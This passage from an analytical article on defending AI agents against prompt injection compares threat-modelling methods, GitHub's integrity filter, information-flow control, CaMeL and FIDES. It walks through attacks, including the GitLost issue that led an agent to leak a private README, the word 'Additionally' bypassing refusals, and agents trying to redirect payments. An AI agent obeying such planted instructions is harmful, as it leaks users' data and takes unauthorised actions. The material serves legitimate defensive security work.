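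OpenAI's account of an attack on ChatGPT gives a reason to concentrate on the sinks. The attack was in an email that looked like an ordinary message about a company restructuring, and it worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. A filter would have had to recognise that the email was deceptive, often without the information needed to tell. ChatGPT therefore also checks whether a request to a web address would send out information from the conversation. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. OpenAI says the model refuses most attacks before this stage, but doesn't give a rate.

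OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure. The analyst traces each path from untrusted text to a serious effect, then looks for an "independent boundary", a limit that still holds if the agent is fooled. In the guide's example, a repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may try to comply, but it can only propose changes, not merge them, and the repository's rules block unsafe ones.

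The path through the company looks like this:

support email → ticket → weekly summary → shared drive → assistant → outgoing email

None of these arrows has such a boundary. The company could add one by requiring approval before the summary reaches the drive or before the assistant's email leaves the company. Approval for outgoing email would protect against text from every channel, but only for that action. As OpenAI points out in a similar case, approval doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop the agent from disclosing them by another permitted route.

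### Should the model itself count as the attacker?

MATRA represents attackers as particular kinds of people. For each route, Van hamme and colleagues compare the attacker's ability with the skill the route needs, then estimate how likely the attack is to succeed against existing controls. They combine the two into a likelihood rating of Low, Moderate or High.

Most attacks have several objectives, such as manipulating the model and getting the data out. An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but must achieve all of them, so the likelihood of the whole attack is:

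likelihood = the minimum, over all objectives, of the highest likelihood among the routes to that objective

With Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3, the risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact.

In the booking example, a customer hides instructions in an email attachment to get other customers' personal records. The likelihood of manipulating the model, the likelihood of sending the data out, and the impact are all High, so the risk is 9, the maximum. Running the assistant's commands in a container without network access doesn't reduce this risk, because the assistant's email tool works outside the container. The developer's chat app also loads images automatically, which gives the attacker a second way to send the data out. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer restricts who can receive the assistant's email and removes suspicious links from its answers. The likelihood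 of manipulating the model stays High because customers have to be able to email the service.

nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, treats the model itself as a potential attacker. Designers should deny it anything they wouldn't give to a hostile person, especially if it handles untrusted data. They don't need to decide whether a customer or a competitor is behind an instruction, or whether the model simply made a mistake.

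The two methods fail differently when the list of writers is incomplete. With MATRA, an analyst who doesn't know about the path from support to the drive will leave out the dishonest customer and rate the drive too low. NCC Group's method would still limit what the assistant could do after reading the drive, but applying it equally to every channel could take away useful tools. nccdavid acknowledges that a model with no access to data or actions would be safest but has limited uses.

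nccdavid's proposed solution brings the list back. One model handles the user's trusted requests and can use tools, while another processes untrusted text without access to private data or sensitive actions. If a shopper asks for a summary of a product's reviews, the tool-using model leaves a placeholder and ordinary code inserts the other model's summary afterwards. The model with tools never reads the reviews. To divide the work this way, the designer has to know which sources contain untrusted text, and the company would have put its drive on the wrong side.

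MATRA is better for deciding what to fix first, because it connects an attacker to a route and a consequence. But its ratings depend on expert judgement, and the paper demonstrates it on only one modelled system. MATRA also gives a route the same rating whether one customer or a million could use it. NCC Group's assumption is a safer default for channels open to anyone, where the analyst can't describe every possible attacker.

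### Which controls come first?

The company should first find and close channels that are open only by accident, because this usually takes little effort. For channels that have to stay open, it should limit what the assistant can do after reading from them. Filters and better models can reduce the remaining risk, but the company shouldn't rely on them alone.

The choice of model can greatly affect how often an injected instruction leads to an attempted unauthorised action. In tests of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, cheaper models attempted such an action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for leading models, though some leading models also had high rates. These were attempts in a test environment, not successful thefts.

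Mellafe Zuvic proposes checking every action against rules that the model can't change. In one test, an agent tried to redirect a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, carried out the request by default, but the new check blocked it because the account wasn't on an approved list. The check also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. Mellafe Zuvic ran these tests on his own tool, with mock payments.

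Such a check is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit the approved list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the rules come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the company kept its approved email recipients in a spreadsheet on the shared drive, all 460 people with access could add an address.

The company uses its second table to divide the assistant's tasks into two kinds. In a closed task, the assistant reads only the drive, the code branch and its memory, and it can send email without approval to recipients on a list that administrators keep elsewhere. If it reads any open channel, the task becomes open, and a person must approve each email.

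| Channel | What the list revealed | Design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Anyone can write to it through the weekly summary | Move all the summaries to a separate folder and treat that folder as open |
| Support tickets | Customers can write to them, not just the 25 agents | Treat them as open |
| Assistant's memory | Text from every other channel can reach it | Delete the existing memories and save new ones only during closed tasks |
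| Repository issues | They have far more writers than the code | Fetch them separately from the code and treat them as open |
| Mailboxes | Few people can read them, but anyone can write to them | Treat them as open and leave them out of tasks that don't need them |
| Default code branch | Committers may have accepted outsiders' text | Keep it closed, but show reviewers any hidden characters |
| Web search | Nothing new | No change |

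Once the summaries are moved, only the 460 direct writers can add content to the drive, and employees can still read the summaries in the new folder. But the assistant can't send email by itself after using them. The company could avoid this by having someone approve each summary instead, but careful checking would take time every week.

Clearing the memory is less convenient because it also deletes harmless preferences. The company has no record of where each preference came from, so it can't keep only the harmless ones.

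Closed tasks still carry risk. An employee could paste a customer's email into a document, and any of the 460 writers could turn hostile. The company accepts this risk because the list of recipients limits where the assistant can send data. It would need to review that decision before giving the assistant a more valuable power, such as paying invoices.

The list of writers doesn't change the threat model for web search. The team already knew that anyone could publish a page and had planned to require approval for any email the assistant wrote after a search. Both tables list the writers as "Anyone", and in both cases an attacker needs no privileges and the same control applies. Identifying the writers on particular websites would be worthwhile only if the company wanted to let the assistant act without approval after reading those sites.

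## Can content be trusted according to who wrote it?

The invented company lets its assistant send email without approval if the assistant has read only sources that few people can write to. This policy bases trust on who can write the content, which departs from the usual convention of distrusting everything except the developer's instructions and the user's request (which may itself contain pasted text). Narisetty and colleagues follow that convention.

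If the assistant treats all content as untrusted, an attacker who steals a staff account gets no extra trust. But the assistant then can't act by itself even on a memo from the finance director, as it could if trust depended on who wrote the content.

### GitHub's integrity filter

GitHub has built graded trust into Agentic Workflows, which lets developers describe a task in plain language for an AI agent to carry out inside GitHub Actions. A preview began in February 2026, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported the full release that November. The trust filter's main setting, min-integrity, replaced a simpler one called lockdown on 19 March, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026).

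The filter rates each issue, pull request, comment and commit by its author's role in the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. In May 2026, GitHub documented these levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Text from owners, members, collaborators, trusted bots and listed trusted users; pull requests in a public repository that don't come from a fork; everything in a private repository |
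| unapproved | Text from past contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including text from people with no history on the project |
| blocked | Text from accounts on a block list |

The workflow's author picks a minimum from the top four levels. When the agent requests open issues, for example, a gateway between the agent and GitHub fetches them, rates each one, and passes on only those that meet the minimum. The removed text can't influence the model because the model never receives it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* contrasts this with filters that look for suspicious content, which attackers can evade by splitting an instruction across several fields.

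In a public repository, the minimum is "approved" unless the author chooses another. Private and internal repositories have no minimum by default, so the agent sees everything. GitHub suggests "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, "unapproved" for sorting community reports, and "none" for detecting spam.

The public default would have removed at least 29 of the 43 hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, because the accounts that posted those 29 had no connection to the project. It would probably have let through the 11 copies of one issue that an attacker posted in their own repositories, because the rating depends on the author's role in the repository that holds the text, and the attacker owned those repositories. A workflow can limit which repositories its agent reads, but by default the agent can read every repository its access token can reach.

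### Working one comment through the rules

A maintainer can raise or lower the rating of a particular item with a label. The gateway starts with the level from the table and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level becomes "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level becomes "approved", unless it was already higher.
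4. If the item has an approval label, the level becomes "approved", unless it was already higher.
5. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Suppose a user with no history on a public project reports a bug. GitHub attaches labels to whole issues and pull requests, so the comment in this example is the one that opens the issue. The comment's starting level is "none".

| Labels on the issue | Rule that applies | Final level | If the minimum is "approved" | If the minimum is "none" |
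|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5 | none | Removed | Shown |
| Approval label | 4 | approved | Shown | Shown |
| Approval and refusal labels | 2 | none | Removed | Shown |

If the author were on the block list, the gateway would remove the comment in all six cases. A refusal label has no effect in a workflow whose minimum is "none", as the last column shows, so a maintainer who marks an issue as dangerous hides it from the agent that fixes bugs but not from the one that looks for spam.

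Some workflows also run a step before the agent starts, for example to collect recent comments. GitHub applies the minimum level to these steps, but not the labels or the lists of blocked and trusted users. If a team has blocked a colleague's stolen account, such a step could still fetch that account's comments and pass them to the agent.

If the team has turned the feature on, maintainers can use emoji reactions to change the approval level of a reply further down the thread. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from someone at the "approved" level raises the comment to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". If a comment gets both, the disapproval takes precedence. People normally use a thumbs-up to show agreement, so a collaborator who likes a suggestion may not realise they have also cleared it for every agent that reads the thread.

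### What an approval is worth

A maintainer may approve an issue without noticing hidden text in it, and the issue's author can also edit the issue after the approval. GitHub's rules attach the approval to the issue rather than to a particular version of its text, so the edited text would presumably keep the higher rating.

The approver may be an agent. GitHub Next's example of an approval label is "triaged", which a team might well let an agent add. A stranger might then get the label applied, as in Google's example workflow, which would make the issue visible to agents with a stricter minimum.

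Rating content by author has the weakness that the Discord game bot exposed, which is that the account that posts a text may not belong to its writer. The bots that the filter rates as "approved" include Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating libraries. Its pull requests usually quote the release notes of the library they update, so that library's maintainers can get text rated "approved" into thousands of projects where they have no role. Template text causes the opposite problem, because maintainers' words appear under a contributor's name.

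Private repositories make this worse because everything in them counts as "approved". Suppose the invented company keeps its bug reports in a private repository, and its helpdesk software copies customers' emails there as issues. Every customer can then write "approved" text. No minimum level would remove customers' issues and keep employees' issues. A minimum of "approved" would remove nothing, and a minimum of "merged" would remove every issue, because only code can be merged.

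The company could work around this by having the helpdesk software add a refusal label to every issue it creates. With a minimum of "approved", the agent would then skip those issues until an employee had read them and removed the label. Adding an approval label wouldn't unblock an issue, because the refusal label takes priority. But to set this up, someone has to know that customers' emails reach the repository, and the filter can't detect that.

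### Was the filter working in GitLost?

GitHub Next acknowledges two limits of the filter. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter still rates the attacker's comments as "approved". The filter also can't prevent leaks between repositories, because GitHub tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block it.

*GitLost*, by Levi of Noma, demonstrated a leak between repositories in July 2026. The test workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and body, could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and could reply with a public comment. Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a note from a vice president of sales. The agent followed it and posted the README files of a public and a private repository in a public comment.

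mcp.directory's *GitLost* quotes the issue. It asked for a new colour on the login page, then for the contents of the public README, and then, after the word "Additionally", for the same file in the private repository. Levi found that this word led the model to answer instead of refusing. The private file contained only a heading and the words "Developer test local".

GitHub doesn't seem to have published its own account. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, the company didn't respond to The Register's questions and hadn't added the warning Noma proposed for its documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an earlier post on the product's security, is the closest thing to an official position. It assumes an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has.

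Levi's account doesn't mention the integrity filter. The compiled workflow that mcp.directory quotes does include it, but the minimum is a variable that the system fills in when the workflow runs, and the value isn't public. The published settings don't specify a minimum either. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| The filter was active and let the issue through correctly | The researchers posted the issue from an account with a role in the repository |
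| The filter was too loose | The minimum was "none" |
| The issue's text didn't pass through the filter | The workflow put the text directly into the prompt, so the gateway had nothing to remove |
| The filter failed | The gateway passed on an issue below the minimum |

Nothing published supports the last explanation. The integrity filter ignores wording, so adding "Additionally" can't have defeated it, although mcp.directory lists it among the defences bypassed by adding one word. The first explanation is quite plausible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories, and an issue from their owner would count as "approved".

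GitLost therefore shows that the agent could leak a private file, but not that a stranger could have made it do so under the default settings. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but under the public default, the gateway should have removed a stranger's issue from anything the agent requested. Noma or GitHub could settle this by repeating the test from an unconnected account and checking the gateway's log, which records every item it removes.

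Several developers argued that this wasn't a flaw in GitHub. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and the researchers had separately given it a token that reached the private one. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi blames the lethal trifecta. The developers are right that a narrower token would have prevented the leak, but rating how far to trust the writer might not have. If a real vice president of sales had innocently asked the same question, the agent could have published the same file.

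### Integrity levels and secrecy labels

The idea behind the filter goes back to Kenneth Biba, whose 1977 report proposed integrity levels for military computer systems. Biba wanted to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Write I(s) for the level of a program or person s, and I(o) for the level of a piece of data o. The strict version of the model has two rules:

- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
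- s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).

GitHub's minimum works like the first rule. An agent at the "approved" level never receives a comment rated "none".

A gentler version lets s read anything but lowers its level to match:

new I(s) = the smaller of I(s) and I(o)

If the agent reads the comment, the agent's level drops to "none" and it can no longer change anything that requires a higher level. Narisetty and colleagues use this version to explain many of the newer defences for agents. The invented company's division into open and closed tasks works the same way.

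*Information-flow control* adds secrecy to this scheme. Each item and each agent has a set of secrecy tags, S, and a set of integrity tags, I. GitHub Next gives the conditions for an agent a and a resource r, such as a file or an issue:

| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| a reads r | S(r) ⊆ S(a) | I(r) ⊇ I(a) |
| a writes to r | S(r) ⊇ S(a) | I(r) ⊆ I(a) |

The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the first set is also in the second, and ⊇ means the reverse.

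In GitLost, the agent could read the private repository, testlocal. Under these rules, it would need the tag "testlocal" in S(a) to do that. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so S(r) is empty. The agent could post a comment there only if S(r) contained "testlocal", so the system would block the comment regardless of who wrote the issue or how they phrased it.

This protection would stop the agent from commenting on any public issue, even to thank someone for a bug report, because the agent has the tag from the start. The team would need one agent for private work and another for public work. GitLost's critics in effect recommended the same split when they asked for narrower tokens.

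The part of GitHub's system that compares tags works the same way whatever the tags mean. A separate component, called a guard, assigns them, and each new data source needs its own guard. Whoever writes a guard for Jira will have to decide how it rates the trustworthiness of each ticket. If the guard checks only which account created a ticket, customers' emails that helpdesk software turns into tickets will get the software's trust rating.

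### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 apply information-flow control more fully. FIDES, from Costa and others at Microsoft, attaches secrecy and integrity labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels on the data involved. FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work, so that the plan doesn't depend on it.

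CaMeL, by Debenedetti and others, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, for example to find Bob's latest email, extract an address from it and send a document there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
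4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those records against the security policy.

An instruction in Bob's email can't add a step to the program, but it can supply a false address, so the last step checks whether the document may be sent there.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. Their comparison gives no summary figure for FIDES.

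CaMeL's result is impressive, but the paper describes ways that data can still leak indirectly. For instance, an attacker might cause an error only when a private value meets some condition, then learn about the value from whether the program stops. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent a planted text from producing a misleading summary. And AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL, so they weren't designed to defeat it. Narisetty and colleagues point to twelve defences of an older type, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time. CaMeL may well do better because its checks don't depend on a model recognising an attack, but it still needs to be tested against attacks adapted to it.

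Both systems also depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. This default is dangerous for a team that has missed a channel, because the system will trust whatever arrives through it.

### Putting the labels inside the model

Another approach is to train the model itself to respect labels. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) labels every token with one of four numbers: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the assistant's earlier words, 2 for the user's input and 3 for all external content.

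They change the model in two places. The number adds a learned signal to each token's internal representation at the start. It also affects *attention*, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Normally, the score between tokens i and j depends only on their representations, h. The new model adds a term, b, for their origins, rᵢ and rⱼ:

score = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

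Here d is the size of the representations. Training makes b strongly negative when the assistant's words draw on outside text, and leaves it near zero when they draw on the user's. The researchers report that almost no attacks succeeded on four datasets, even those designed with full access to the model, and that general usefulness stayed close to the original model's.

The method assumes that the application labels every passage correctly and that attackers can't change the labels. Zhang, Huang and Gu think this is easy because an application already knows which text came from outside. That is true of a web page it has just fetched, but text that a user pastes from the same page is labeled 2. The assistant's own output is labeled 1, even when it repeats a stranger's text. None of the four labels separates colleagues from strangers, so the method builds the same distrust of both into the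 model.

### What each position costs in usefulness

Uniform distrust lets an agent read everything but restricts what it can do afterwards. GitHub's filter lets the agent do more but hides some of what it would otherwise read. The better choice depends on the task:

| Task | With uniform distrust | With graded trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug using only merged code | A person or a fixed rule must check the result | The agent could work alone |
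| Find duplicate bug reports | The agent reads them all, but its actions are limited | At the public default, the agent misses outsiders' reports |
| Add a meeting from a stranger's email to the calendar | The user must confirm it | The user must confirm it, or the agent doesn't see the email |

The duplicate finder is a serious problem for grading. The agent receives a shorter list without being told that anything is missing, so it could report that nobody has mentioned a bug when twenty strangers have. A search that leaves out external email has the same problem. If the team lowers the minimum to "none", the agent can read the reports, but in that case GitHub advises against applying its output without review. The two positions therefore lead to much the same design for channels that exist to collect text from strangers. They differ substantially only for channels with few writers, such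 as a default branch or a folder that only the finance team can edit.

Estimates of how much uniform distrust reduces an agent's performance vary a lot. CaMeL lost seven percentage points on AgentDojo, and another system, RTBAS, had a reported loss of about 2%. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a set of rules without tracking who wrote the data. Successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but completed tasks also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. In the office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without Progent, yet adding it cut completed tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%. These results come from a small model that was already a weak agent, so a stronger one might lose much less. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of defence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

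There seems to be no comparable measurement for GitHub's filter. A fair test would run the same agents on the same public repositories at each minimum level and count the successful attacks and the useful reports the agents missed.

GitHub also treats the agent as untrusted, even after it has read only approved text. The agent can propose changes but not make them. After it finishes, other programs check the type and number of changes it proposed, and remove secrets and unwanted links. This limits the damage when a trusted writer's account is stolen or the filter misjudges who wrote something. But InfoQ points out that these safeguards don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so a team can lose the protections by changing a workflow's settings.
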